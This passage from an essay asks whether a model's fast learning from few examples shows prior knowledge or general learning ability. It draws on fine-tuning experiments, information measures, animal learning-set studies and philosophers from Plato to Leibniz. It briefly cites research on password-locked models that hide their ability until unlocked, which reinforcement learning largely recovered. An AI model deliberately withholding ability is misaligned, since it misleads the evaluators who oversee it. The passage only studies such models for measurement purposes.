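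A hundred 16-bit parameters hold 1,600 bits, as much as 200 characters of plain text. The parameters are chosen at random, so the choice adds no information about the task. Fine-tuning can therefore have added at most 1,600 bits, and the model produces its better answers with billions of weights unchanged from pretraining.

Learning with few adjustable parameters is better evidence for the view than learning from few examples. If all of a model's weights can be adjusted, training on forty descriptions might change it a good deal, but a hundred adjustable numbers leave much less room for change. Still, a reader who understands the words can learn something new from a couple of lines. "People repeat what has rewarded them" takes 36 characters, and a model with a general notion of reward could perhaps store that rule in very few parameters without having known it before. It may also take many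 examples to find the right values for those few parameters.

Even smaller changes can be enough in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers and sees no demonstrations. A program or a person scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school-level math word problems. They fixed a few directions in which the weights could move and trained only the numbers that set how far to move in each. With 13 such numbers, 26 bytes in total, the model reached 91% accuracy.

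It is less clear how much of that was improvement. Morris and colleagues give the starting score as 76% in their text, but their results table lists 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for a smaller one, so the gain was either about 15 points or about 3. The evidence from harder problems is more convincing. Across six sets of problems, including GSM8K, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 55.2% with full training. These results also call for some caution, because Morris and colleagues took the 40.3% and 55.2% figures from other researchers' work.

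With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning brought the model to 95% on GSM8K, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains on written solutions, brought it to only 84%. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to store under each method. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce every word of a solution, including incidental details of style. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, but that bit depends only on whether the answer was right. The same ability can therefore look easy or hard to bring out depending on the training method, which is another reason not to treat learning speed as a direct measure of what a model already knows.

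Reinforcement learning can also work with very little data. Morris and colleagues cite a finding by Wang and colleagues (2025) that a single example is enough under certain settings. This seems to support the view strongly, because one problem can't teach a whole course's worth of mathematics, and without a demonstration the model has to produce the successful reasoning itself before the procedure can reward it. Greenblatt and colleagues found similar evidence when they tried reinforcement learning on their locked models. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in criticising code, provided that the locked model's ordinary answers were good enough to start with. When those answers were random tokens, it recovered nothing, because there was no good behaviour to reward.

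However, these results vary between model families. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models at every scale on GSM8K, and they suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, the difference supports the view, since the family with more prior exposure needed the smaller change. But Qwen may then be recalling solutions to the test problems or close variants of them, in which case its success after a tiny change wouldn't show that it can reason about unfamiliar problems. The two families also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish that exposure caused the difference.

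The effect of model size is just as hard to interpret. Larger models in these experiments needed smaller changes to reach 95% of their best performance. They probably know more than small models, but they are probably also better at learning.

### How the bits per example change with more data

A researcher can fine-tune the same model on larger and larger datasets, compute the excess description length (EDL) each time, and divide it by the number of examples. This gives the average number of useful bits the model took from each example. According to Donoway and colleagues, this average falls steadily as the dataset grows in elicitation, but rises before it falls in teaching. If the difference is reliable, the shape of the curve could reveal prior knowledge even when no single measurement does.

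Three simplified models help explain the difference. In the first, the learner already has a set of candidate rules and has to find out which one applies. Suppose there are 64 rules, and each question has four possible answers, each predicted by a quarter of the remaining rules. The first label leaves 16 rules, the second leaves 4 and the third leaves 1. Each label provides two bits of information, so after three examples the learner has absorbed 6 bits and has nothing left to learn. This averages 0.6 bits per example over 10 examples, and 0.06 over 100.

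In the second model, the task consists of many separate concepts, and the learner must see an example of each. Mathematicians know this as the coupon collector's problem, after the person who keeps buying packets until they have every coupon in the set. Let K be the number of concepts and Δ (delta) the number of bits by which the loss on a concept falls once the model has seen it. Donoway and colleagues derive this approximation for n examples:

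EDL per example = (KΔ ÷ n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

At first, almost every example introduces a new concept and takes many bits to send. But the final test loss is also high, because most of the test questions are about concepts the model hasn't seen. EDL subtracts that loss once for every training example, so the total is small. As the model sees more concepts, the test loss drops, less is subtracted per example, and the total EDL grows roughly with the square of n. Once the model has seen nearly all the concepts, the total levels off at KΔ, and further examples only lower the EDL per example.

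With 100 concepts and one bit to gain on each, the two models compare as follows.

| Examples | Bits per example, choosing among 64 known rules | Bits per example, learning 100 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 179 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.10 |

The second column of figures peaks at about 1.8 examples per concept, when about a sixth of the concepts have still not appeared in any example. On average, it takes 519 random examples for all 100 concepts to appear.

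The coverage model provides one of the view's better arguments about the forty descriptions. Suppose that predicting human behaviour required 200 separate pieces of knowledge, about grief, debt, embarrassment and so on. Forty random descriptions would touch on about 36 of them. If the fine-tuned model predicted well across all 200, it could hardly have learned the other 164 from the descriptions. It must have already had them or been able to derive them from the 36 and its other knowledge. Donoway and colleagues exclude the possibility that it derived them by assuming that nothing learned about one concept helps with another.

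The third model adds the format of the answers. Suppose a language model can gain a total of 3 bits from learning the format, all within the first few examples, and must also learn the 100 concepts. The average gain is 0.62 bits per example after 5 examples and 0.23 after 25. It then climbs to 0.32 after 179, as the gains from the concepts come to outweigh those from the format. A researcher who stopped at 25 examples would see a steadily falling curve and might report elicitation, although the model was still being taught the concepts. Donoway and colleagues describe this early dip in the main part of their paper, but in their appendix's derivation the average rises from the start. The two accounts agree if the model learns the format from fewer examples than the experiment's smallest dataset contains.

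This exposes a weakness in the whole method. Even the learner that chooses among 64 rules has a rising phase, but it ends after three examples. The same is true of models A and B from the worked example. Model A's average jumps from zero to 1.8 bits at 5 examples and then falls, while B's does the same at 60. If the smallest dataset had 10 examples and the largest had 60, A's average would appear only to fall and B's only to rise. Yet the worked example includes no information about what either model knew beforehand. The shape of the curve therefore largely reflects how fast a model learned, and a quick learner without the knowledge could produce the curve that Donoway and colleagues associate with elicitation.

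An experiment might settle what the toy models can't. *Bits That Count* reports the two patterns across arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, and links them to prior knowledge through controlled experiments. Donoway and colleagues describe one such experiment in a preview of a companion paper. A model first learned a skill, such as multiplication written with operators, and then trained on a target task that would otherwise have required teaching. Learning the skill first cut the information the model needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the curve changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern.

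This is the most direct evidence for the view. The researchers changed what the model knew and kept the rest much the same, so a difference in general learning ability is unlikely to explain so large an effect. Prior knowledge makes learning much faster, but other factors might too. The models in the preview had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and a much larger model might need few bits even for a skill that nobody had taught it. To rule this out, researchers would have to run the experiment on a model that learns very well and certainly lacks the skill.

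Donoway and colleagues also report a difference in how many parameters the two processes need. Developers often save memory by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, instead of the whole model. In elicitation, adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning once EDL exceeded roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter, while in teaching the limit was above 1 bit. If a parameter can store a whole bit in teaching, lack of space can't be why adapters fall behind at a tenth or a hundredth of a bit in elicitation. The reason for the difference is unclear, and Donoway and colleagues leave the question open.

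### The shortest program for a task

Small datasets, small changes to the weights and short prompts all seem to support the view, but researchers have measured them in different units. Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert them all into the length of the shortest computer program that performs a task at a given level, first without a language model and then with one.

A task, on their definition, consists of the possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring the outputs. A program's score is its expected score on a random input. Task complexity then has two forms, for any target score δ:

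C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

C(T, δ | model) = length of the shortest program that does so when it can also use the model's weights

The difference between them is the information that the model contains about the task:

information in the model = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | model)

If the shortest program for a task were 10 million bits long without the model and 5,000 bits long with it, the model would contain 9,995,000 bits of information about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many tasks need a long program without a model and only a short one with it. The definition also addresses critics' finding that a few examples didn't bring models to their best performance. A model may need few bits to reach 70% and many more to reach 90%, so any claim about it has to include a target score.

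No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore look for short programs that work, each of which gives an upper limit on the task's complexity. Their programs are Python scripts, and standard software libraries don't count toward their length. Some scripts contain training examples, compressed using the model, and fine-tune the model on them before answering. This is close to Alice's message to Bob, except that the script must also contain the questions. Other scripts contain an adapter or a prompt.

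The experiments used three pretrained models, which initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 characters, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of roughly 1.2 million bits, or about 150,000 characters, raised it only to 78.4%. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised a smaller model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.63 to 34.43.

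The shortest of these programs mostly worked by adding a prompt, so part of the gain may have come from showing the model what sort of answer to write. This would fit the view well, because a pretrained model that solves seven in ten problems after reading a few lines of text could presumably already do most of the mathematics.

Training after pretraining made the programs shorter still. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After its developers' full post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference to the score. This resembles the experiment in which a model was first taught multiplication and a short program could then elicit the skill. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the post-training included GSM8K's training problems, which could explain part of the effect.

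All these figures are for the program that uses a model. Nobody knows the shortest program that solves school mathematics problems without one, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that they can't estimate its length, so they can't measure the difference between the two lengths, which was meant to be the information in the model. That difference is probably very large for GSM8K. Nobody has even a rough figure for the task of predicting what a man will do with a wallet he has found on a train.

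Even an exact figure would not answer the developer's question, because the definition includes every way a model can shorten a program. A large difference between the two program lengths, like a short codelength, could come from prior knowledge or from quick learning.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare pretrained models with untrained ones. Olmo3-7B scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K with random initial weights, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. The gap confirms the widely accepted view that pretraining matters enormously, but the untrained network could have failed because it didn't know mathematics, couldn't read English, or had no practice in finding patterns in a few examples. A more informative baseline would be a model that reads and learns as well as the pretrained one but has never encountered any mathematics.

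## The view that fast learning shows a good general learner

On the second of the three views, the scientific model learned about people from the forty descriptions themselves, and it needed so few because its other training had made it good at learning. Psychologists saw something similar in monkeys long ago.

### Learning sets

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow described an experiment in which monkeys chose between two objects, one of which had food under it. The food stayed with the same object for several trials, and then the monkeys faced a new pair. Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reports the results for 344 such problems. On the first eight, the monkeys chose correctly on the second trial 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. On the last 112, they did so more than 90% of the time.

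On the first trial of each problem, a monkey could only guess, because nothing about the two new objects showed which one had the food. An experienced monkey needed only that guess to work out which object to choose from then on. If it found food, it chose the same object again, and if it didn't, it switched to the other. Psychologists call this strategy win-stay, lose-shift.

In each of the last 112 problems, the monkey began at chance and was nearly always right after one trial. One trial was enough because there were only two possibilities, and the trial supplied the one bit needed to choose between them. But one trial can seem too little to teach anything. A researcher who saw only these problems could therefore follow the four-step argument from fast learning and wrongly conclude that the monkey had already known where the food was.

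Medin rules out two other explanations of the improvement. The monkeys could not have learned one solution to all the problems, because a feature that went with food in one might not do so in the next. They probably weren't just getting used to the apparatus either, because monkeys in these studies usually had plenty of practice with it beforehand. Harlow concluded that his monkeys had acquired "a generalized ability to learn any discrimination problem". He doubted that they remembered the earlier problems, but he seems to have been wrong about that. In a 1959 study that Medin describes, four monkeys still chose correctly about 90% of the time on 72 familiar pairs after gaps of 30 to 210 days. But such memories were no help with objects the monkeys had never seen.

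The ability was also less general than Harlow's phrase suggests. Monkeys that spent 2,000 trials on only six pairs learned new pairs no better than monkeys without that practice. Three other monkeys practised on 168 problems about colour and then moved to problems about form. At first they performed at chance on the second trial of each form problem, although they improved faster than they had with colours. Medin argues that learning sets need not involve any complex abstraction.

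*Learning to Learn* (Thomas, 2019) recounts that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson had described the effect in 1942. Bateson distinguished the slope of a single learning curve from the change in that slope over a series of similar tasks, which he called deutero-learning. Harlow could observe this change because he had hundreds of curves from the same animals, whereas the developer has only one curve.

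Even a long series of problems can give a misleading measure of an animal's ability to learn. After 1,800 problems with visible objects, one rat chose correctly on only 60% of second trials. Thomas and a colleague later gave three rats problems with odours instead, and the rats averaged 87% on the second trial over problems 16 to 30. The first rat's poor score may have reflected its eyesight more than its ability to learn.

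### Learning what kind of rule to look for

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, explains mathematically how practice on many tasks can make a new one easier. A learner chooses its answer from a set of candidate rules called its hypothesis space. If the space is very large, the learner needs many examples to eliminate the wrong candidates, but a small space may not contain a good rule. An expert usually chooses the space by hand, and this choice is a large part of the learner's inductive bias.

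Baxter's learner chooses its own hypothesis space by training on several tasks from an environment, his term for a collection of related tasks. It looks for a space that contains a good rule for each task it trains on. When the tasks are to recognise different handwritten characters, for instance, removing small rotations helps with every character, including those the learner hasn't trained on.

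For a neural network that learns which features of its input to use, Baxter proves that the number of examples required for each task grows no faster than

a + b/n

Here n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples the learner would need if it already had the right features, and b measures the complexity of the sets of features it could choose. If a is 20 and b is 10,000, then, ignoring constant factors, a learner with one task needs 10,020 examples. With 100 tasks it needs 120 examples for each, and with 10,000 tasks it needs 21. After 10,000 tasks, the features will probably also suit a new task from the same environment, so the learner can pick it up from about 20 examples.

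This is the second view in mathematical form. The learner knew from the earlier tasks which features matter, but it had to learn from the 20 examples which rule about those features holds in the new task.

Baxter's result guarantees fast learning only on new tasks from the same environment as the training tasks. The scientific model was trained to predict what a chemical, a planet or a colony of ants will do next. Nobody knows whether predicting what a man will do with a wallet belongs to the same environment, and if it doesn't, the result gives no reason to expect fast learning.

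### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Some researchers treat fast learning as the mark of intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of it, because a developer can "buy" any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. He defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking account of what it knew, how much experience it had, and how far each task required it to go beyond that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Each task contributes roughly this much to the total:

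skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Model A learned the task from 5 examples, and model B learned it from 60. If they began with the same knowledge, A is the better learner, but if they are equally good learners, A began with more knowledge. Their learning curves can therefore measure either intelligence or knowledge if the researcher holds the other fixed, but the developer has held neither fixed.

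Chollet proposes a way to measure prior knowledge, so that researchers can control for it:

prior knowledge = [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] ÷ H(S)

S is the shortest program that performs the task well enough, H(S) is the length of the shortest description of S, and the second term is the length of the shortest description of S that can make use of the system as it was before training. This is roughly the difference between program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues later used, expressed as a fraction. But Chollet's initial system includes its learning procedure as well as whatever it has stored, so a good learning procedure could count as prior knowledge.

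His informal discussion supports the opposite view. He separates knowledge of the world from what he calls meta-learning priors, the assumptions that govern how a system learns, and he regards these priors as part of intelligence. He concedes that the distinction is subjective. The human ability to navigate in two dimensions, for example, could count as either.

Chollet's practical solution was a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, whose puzzles require only the kinds of knowledge that people seem to be born with, about objects, numbers, geometry, and agents that pursue goals. The last kind is awkward for the developer because a model could learn from papers about ants that some things pursue goals, and that expectation might help it considerably in predicting people from forty examples.

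*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. The second view depends only on the weaker claim that some models learn unfamiliar things from fewer examples than others do.

### Pretraining without the relevant content

Several groups have tested whether neural networks improve in this way, which theorems and studies of monkeys can't establish. They trained networks on data with no information about a later task and checked whether the networks then learned that task faster.

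In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained an image classifier on 20,000 small photographs from CIFAR10 with random labels. They then fine-tuned it on 25,000 other photographs, with either real labels or new random ones. The classifier learned both kinds of labels faster than a network that started from scratch, although the first set of labels had contained no rule to learn. Maennel and colleagues had returned the weights to their original overall size before fine-tuning, because larger weights alone can speed up training.

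The network had learned something about the photographs, because its first-layer weights had lined up with the main directions in which small patches of the images vary. In a simple network, Maennel and colleagues reproduced almost all of the benefit by drawing new random weights with the same pattern of variation. They then calculated starting weights for three layers directly from the images, and these worked as well as layers transferred from a network trained on random labels. With the calculated weights, test accuracy was 40% after 100 training steps on real labels, compared with 31% for ordinary starting weights. After 1,000 steps the gap had narrowed, with accuracies of 56% and 53%.

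In other settings, the random labels slowed later training. In the examples Maennel and colleagues illustrate, final accuracy on real labels was lower whether training had sped up or slowed down. The photographs in both stages also came from the same collection, so the first stage provided some information about the inputs to the second.

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, removed that overlap as well. They took an untrained language model with 60 million parameters and trained it on strings of arbitrary tokens. In one version it only had to copy each string. In another it had to drop any token that had already appeared, turning "a a c b a b" into "a c b". A more elaborate exercise, LIME, involved substituting symbols according to rules. They then fine-tuned each model on six practical tasks, with between 2,700 and 87,000 examples, and calculated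 how much of the benefit of ordinary pretraining it had obtained:

share of benefit = (score − score from scratch) ÷ (score after ordinary pretraining − score from scratch)

The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on three of the tasks, and the average share over all six.

| First stage of training | Reading comprehension | Questions into formal queries (WebQSP) | Java into C# | Average share of benefit |
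|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 28.2 | 57.0 | 0% |
| Copying strings | 26.1 | 69.8 | 57.8 | 46% |
| Dropping repeated tokens | 48.3 | 72.2 | 59.4 | 65% |
| LIME | 50.4 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 67% |
| Wikipedia, 10,000 steps | 67.1 | 79.6 | 60.2 | 77% |
| Ordinary pretraining, 524,000 steps | 77.5 | 83.1 | 61.6 | 100% |

On formal queries, a model that had only copied meaningless strings in its first training stage went on to answer 69.8% correctly, compared with 28.2% for a model with no first stage. Copying taught the model to carry tokens from its input to its output, which is useful in almost any task that involves text, but can't have taught it English or the query language.

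Part of the gain didn't require such a skill. Wu and colleagues drew new random weights with the same averages and spreads as the weights of a model trained on artificial strings, which destroyed whatever the individual weights had encoded. Models that started from the new weights still got 39% of the benefit of ordinary pretraining. Changing a single number in the usual starting weights gave 21%. An untrained network therefore learns slowly partly because it starts from unhelpful weights, so comparing a trained model with an untrained one can make almost any earlier training seem to have taught the model something.

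Other researchers have used artificial data that resemble language in structure but contain no words. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, trained models on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule, before giving them limited amounts of English, Japanese or Basque. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, measured how much less ordinary text models needed after this kind of training. Their best formal language used 64 kinds of bracket. Every opening bracket had to be closed, but pairs could cross, as in "( [ ) ]".

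A billion-parameter model first trained on these bracket strings reached the same loss on natural language as one trained only on about 1.6 billion tokens of text, while using a third fewer tokens in total. It also did better on grammar tests. For a smaller model, the best amount of bracket training was about 30 million tokens, and too much made it worse at learning language. Strings that repeated themselves didn't help, and random strings were harmful, so the benefit doesn't come from just any earlier training.

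Hu and colleagues also found that attention heads, which relate tokens to one another, formed during training on the bracket strings and stayed important for grammar afterward. The strings might therefore have taught the model that later words can depend on much earlier ones in nested or crossing patterns, but they contain no facts about the world.

### Effective data transferred

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) express the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. Effective data transferred is the extra fine-tuning data that a network of the same size would need to reach the same loss if it trained from scratch. If a pretrained model reaches some loss after 1,000 examples and an untrained one reaches it after 50,000, pretraining has been worth 49,000 examples. When fine-tuning data are scarce, Hernandez and colleagues find that this quantity follows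 a power law, which *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) states as:

effective data transferred = k × D^α × N^β

D is the amount of fine-tuning data, N is the number of parameters, and researchers fit k, α and β to their results. If β were 0.4, a model ten times as large would transfer about 2.5 times as much. Hernandez and colleagues interpret the exponents as measures of how general the model is and how similar the pretraining data are to the fine-tuning data.

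They also compared networks of different sizes on a fixed amount of data. Networks trained from scratch stopped improving beyond a certain size because they had run out of data. Pretrained networks kept improving as they grew, though more slowly than they would have with unlimited data. Size alone therefore doesn't explain why large language models learn so much from a few examples. They also need something they gained in pretraining, and larger models seem to have gained more of it.

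The benefit measured by effective data transferred could come from knowledge or from an ability to learn. The network used for comparison starts from scratch and has neither, so the measure combines the two. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' comparison with an untrained model did the same.

### Simple tasks need few bits

Another difficulty for the first view is the simple-task problem, which appears when we measure learning in bits. A model may take little information from its training labels because the task contains little.

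Suppose a learner can state many rules, each of which predicts every label with certainty, and writes them in a code of the kind that Alice used. Before it sees any labels, it gives a rule that is L bits long a weight of 2^(−L). By Kraft's inequality, the weights of all the rules add up to at most 1. The learner predicts each label by a weighted vote among the rules that have not yet made a mistake. If one of its rules is correct, the probability that the learner gives to the whole sequence of labels is at least that rule's weight. Therefore:

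total codelength ≤ −log₂ 2^(−L) = L bits

A correct rule ten bits long thus limits the total to ten bits, whether there are a hundred labels or a million. The learner only has to be able to state the rule, and needs no hint that it is the right one. Model A had an excess description length (EDL) of 9 bits, which is about what such a learner might need for a nine-bit rule. So neither a small EDL nor the falling curve that Donoway and colleagues associate with elicitation is enough to establish prior knowledge.

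The developer may have set an easy task without realising it. Suppose that in most of the forty descriptions, and in most of the test cases, the person did whatever took less effort. A model could find that rule after a few labels and then score well, even if it knew nothing else about people. To allow for this, the developer would also have to measure how many bits the same task takes for a similar model that certainly lacks the knowledge.

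A rule's length depends on the terms in which the learner can state it. "Whichever takes less effort" is short for a model that already represents effort, but could be very long for one that doesn't. The simple-task problem therefore shows only that the model need not have learned the rule in pretraining, though it may still have learned something relevant there.

The same problem makes quick success weaker evidence of a good general learner. Chollet's generalisation difficulty is zero if the simplest program that fits the training examples also works on the test, and such a task adds nothing to a system's intelligence on his measure. His example of a harder task uses points on a line, with −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true. A learner might adopt the simple rule that positive numbers are true, but that rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that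 stores the points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. If the forty descriptions follow a simple rule, the scientific model may have learned them quickly without being an especially good learner or knowing much about people.

### How large generic gains can be

Someone who holds the first view can accept all this and reply that general learning ability speeds up learning only by a limited amount, which researchers can measure. If training without relevant content makes a model learn at most twice as fast, and a model learns some subject a hundred times as fast as expected, general learning ability can't explain the whole difference.

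The numbers appear to support this reply. Hu and colleagues cut the tokens needed by a third, which makes learning only about 1.5 times as efficient, and training on too many brackets did harm. When Donoway and colleagues taught a model a relevant skill first, the information it needed for the target task fell by a factor of 10 to 100. Wu and colleagues also gained more from 10,000 steps of training on Wikipedia than from 30,000 steps on the artificial strings of LIME.

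But these factors measure different things. Hu and colleagues counted the tokens a model needed to learn a language from scratch, while Donoway and colleagues counted the bits a model already fluent in English needed to learn one more skill. The second experiment shows how much relevant knowledge can help, but it sets no upper limit on how much general learning ability could help with the same task.

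Text seems to train general abilities as well as knowledge of language, and to train them better than LIME's artificial exercises do. Wu and colleagues found that LIME obtained 67% of the benefit of ordinary pretraining. The reply could be extended by attributing the remaining 33% to knowledge of language, but the share LIME missed was largest on the tasks that involve the least English. It missed more than half of the benefit on translating Java into C# and on predicting which chemicals could produce a given compound, but only about 15% on summarising English articles. The shares for the first two tasks are less reliable, because the full benefit there was only four or five points. Still, pretraining on text beat artificial strings on both, and most of that advantage can hardly have come from knowing English. The gains from artificial data are therefore a lower limit on generic gains.

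Another formula in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* shows what an upper limit would depend on:

loss = (G + A × p^(−α)) × f^(−β) + E

Here p is one more than the number of pretraining tokens, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are fitted constants. More pretraining shrinks the term with A but leaves G alone. By comparing the loss with and without pretraining, we can work out the most that any amount of pretraining could multiply the fine-tuning data:

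largest multiple = [(G + A) ÷ G]^(1/β)

If G is 0.2, A is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the limit is 25. If G is 0.02 and A is 0.98, with the same β, it is 2,500. Baxter's bound allows a similarly large reduction in the number of examples needed. In the case where a first task takes 10,020 examples and a later one takes about 20, practice on other tasks reduces the number by a factor of about 500.

Generic gains may well be bounded, then, but the bound could be far above the factor of 1.5 from the bracket experiment. The developer would need to measure it on the kind of model in question, by testing how quickly a model trained on millions of scientific papers learns a subject that is certainly new to it. Results from a network of 60 million parameters trained to copy strings can't provide that figure.

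## The view that knowledge and ease of learning cannot be separated

To test how quickly a model learns a subject that is new to it, the developer must first decide what counts as new. The scientific model had read no descriptions of people, but it had read about ants, nerve cells and the feeding habits of rats. It would probably learn a subject close to these faster than a remote one. On the third view, prior knowledge of a subject is just this kind of closeness. "Already knows" and "learns easily" are points on a single scale, which runs from subjects a model could never learn to subjects on which it needs no training. If so, we cannot say simply whether the forty descriptions elicited an understanding of people or taught it, only how far along the scale the model already was.

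Philosophers argued over the same problem in human learners long before anyone built a language model.

### The boy in the *Meno*

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates claims that what people call learning is really recollection. To prove it, he questions a slave boy from Meno's household about geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long, which has an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The boy says four feet. Socrates gets him to work out that four-foot sides would make sixteen square feet. The boy then tries three feet, which makes nine, and admits that he doesn't know. Socrates draws four copies of the first square, arranged in a larger square, and cuts each copy in half with a diagonal. The four diagonals enclose a square made of four halves. Its area is eight square feet, so the side the boy was looking for is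 the diagonal of the original square.

Socrates then reasons that the boy must either have acquired this knowledge at some time or always have had it. Meno, in whose house the boy was born, is certain that nobody ever taught him geometry. Socrates concludes that the boy's soul had the knowledge before he was born.

This is the four-step argument from fast learning, with a previous existence in place of pretraining. Its third step, that the lesson was too short to have taught the boy, depends on Socrates' claim that he only asks questions and never teaches. That claim is hard to accept because Socrates draws the diagonals himself. The argument also leaves out the possibility that the boy worked out the answer during the conversation, which is how the second view would explain his progress.

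But Socrates says the boy has only true opinions so far, which the questions have stirred up "as in a dream". The boy would need to hear the same questions many times, in different forms, before he knew the matter as well as anyone. Plato therefore puts him between ignorance and knowledge. The third view requires such an intermediate state, though it doesn't require Plato's claim that the boy had an earlier life.

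### Two ways of being able to know

In *De Anima*, Aristotle distinguishes three senses in which a person can be a knower. Every human being is a knower in the first sense, because human beings can learn. Someone who has learned grammar is a knower in the second sense, because he can use his knowledge whenever he likes unless something external prevents him. He is a knower in the full sense while he is using it, for instance to recognise a particular letter A.

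A person moves from the first state to the second through instruction, which changes him. Moving from the second to the third does not change him in the same way, just as building a house does not change a builder. Aristotle writes that whatever causes this move "ought not to be called teaching but something else", and researchers now call it elicitation.

A password-locked model is in the second state, because it has the ability and can use it as soon as somebody supplies the password. The scientific model is harder to classify, because no prompt worked but forty labelled descriptions did. The descriptions may have removed an obstacle to using what the model had learned from any text about people that slipped through the filter. If no such text got through, the descriptions taught the model the ability.

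Aristotle illustrates the difference with a boy who may become a general and an adult who may become one. The example fits the third view better than his own, because boys become adults gradually. A boy is closer to commanding an army at fifteen than he was at five, and he doesn't change from one kind of potential general to the other on any particular birthday. Aristotle remarks that the two states have no separate names.

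### Locke's objection and Leibniz's reply

In the seventeenth century, many philosophers believed that some principles are innate, such as "it is impossible for the same thing to be and not to be". One of their arguments was that everybody, even a child, agrees with such a principle as soon as they hear it and understand the words. They inferred that the principle must have been in the mind already.

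In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, John Locke replied that people agree just as readily that one and two make three, that white is not black, and that two bodies cannot be in the same place. If ready agreement proved that a principle was innate, these would be innate too, along with the ideas of colour and number they contain. Ready agreement shows only that a statement is self-evident. This is much like the simple-task problem, in which a model needs few bits because there is little to learn.

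Locke also explained why some truths seem to come without effort. A child sees that three and four make seven once it can count to seven and understands equality. It sees that eighteen and nineteen make thirty-seven only later, because the ideas behind those words take longer to acquire, though the last step is no harder. On this account, a learner can spend a long time acquiring the ideas and then reach the conclusion almost at once. The scientific model may have spent its whole pretraining acquiring ideas such as reward, cost and habit, and needed the forty descriptions only for the last step.

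Someone could still say that the capacity to know these truths is innate. Locke answered that every truth anyone ever learns would then be innate, as would truths that people could have learned but never did. He wrote that truths "must all be innate or all adventitious" (acquired from outside). Believers in innate principles would then be making the same claim as their opponents, but in misleading words, since nobody had denied that people can learn.

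The objection also applies to the third view. If ease of learning is a degree of knowledge, a model that could learn any subject from enough examples already knows every subject a little, including the ones its developers removed. A supporter can accept this and reply that the amount may be very small. But then a developer learns nothing from hearing that the model knew about people to some degree without also hearing what the degree was.

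Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz replied to Locke in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written around 1704 but not published until 1765. He agreed that a bare capacity is not knowledge, but thought the mind also has dispositions that incline it towards some truths rather than others. He compared the mind to a block of marble. A sculptor can carve Hercules from a uniform block, but could carve any other figure just as well. If the veins in the marble already trace the shape of Hercules, then Hercules is in a way innate in the block, even though the sculptor still has to work to uncover him.

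Leibniz also pointed out that we remember many things we are not thinking about, so something can be in the mind without our noticing it. The memory experiments support him. The students who failed both tests on 17 and QUEEN did not perceive the association, yet it still sped up their relearning.

The third view can answer Locke with Leibniz's analogy of the mind to veined marble. The veins can be faint or strong, and the less carving remains, the more the marble contributed. Researchers have since found ways to measure how much learning remains, which corresponds to the carving.

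### Information that an observer can use

The standard measure of information, introduced by the mathematician Claude Shannon, doesn't depend on how much computation it takes to extract the information. The Shannon information that X contains about Y is the average number of bits by which knowing X shortens the best possible code for Y, assuming unlimited computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. The messages contain a great deal of Shannon information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would break the cipher, but they are useless to anyone who can't break it.

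Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to a family of predictors, V, which contains every predictor that the observer is able to use:

usable information from X to Y = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average codelength that any predictor in the family achieves for Y without access to X, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest with access to X. The family must allow predictors to ignore X, so that access to it can never make the best prediction worse.

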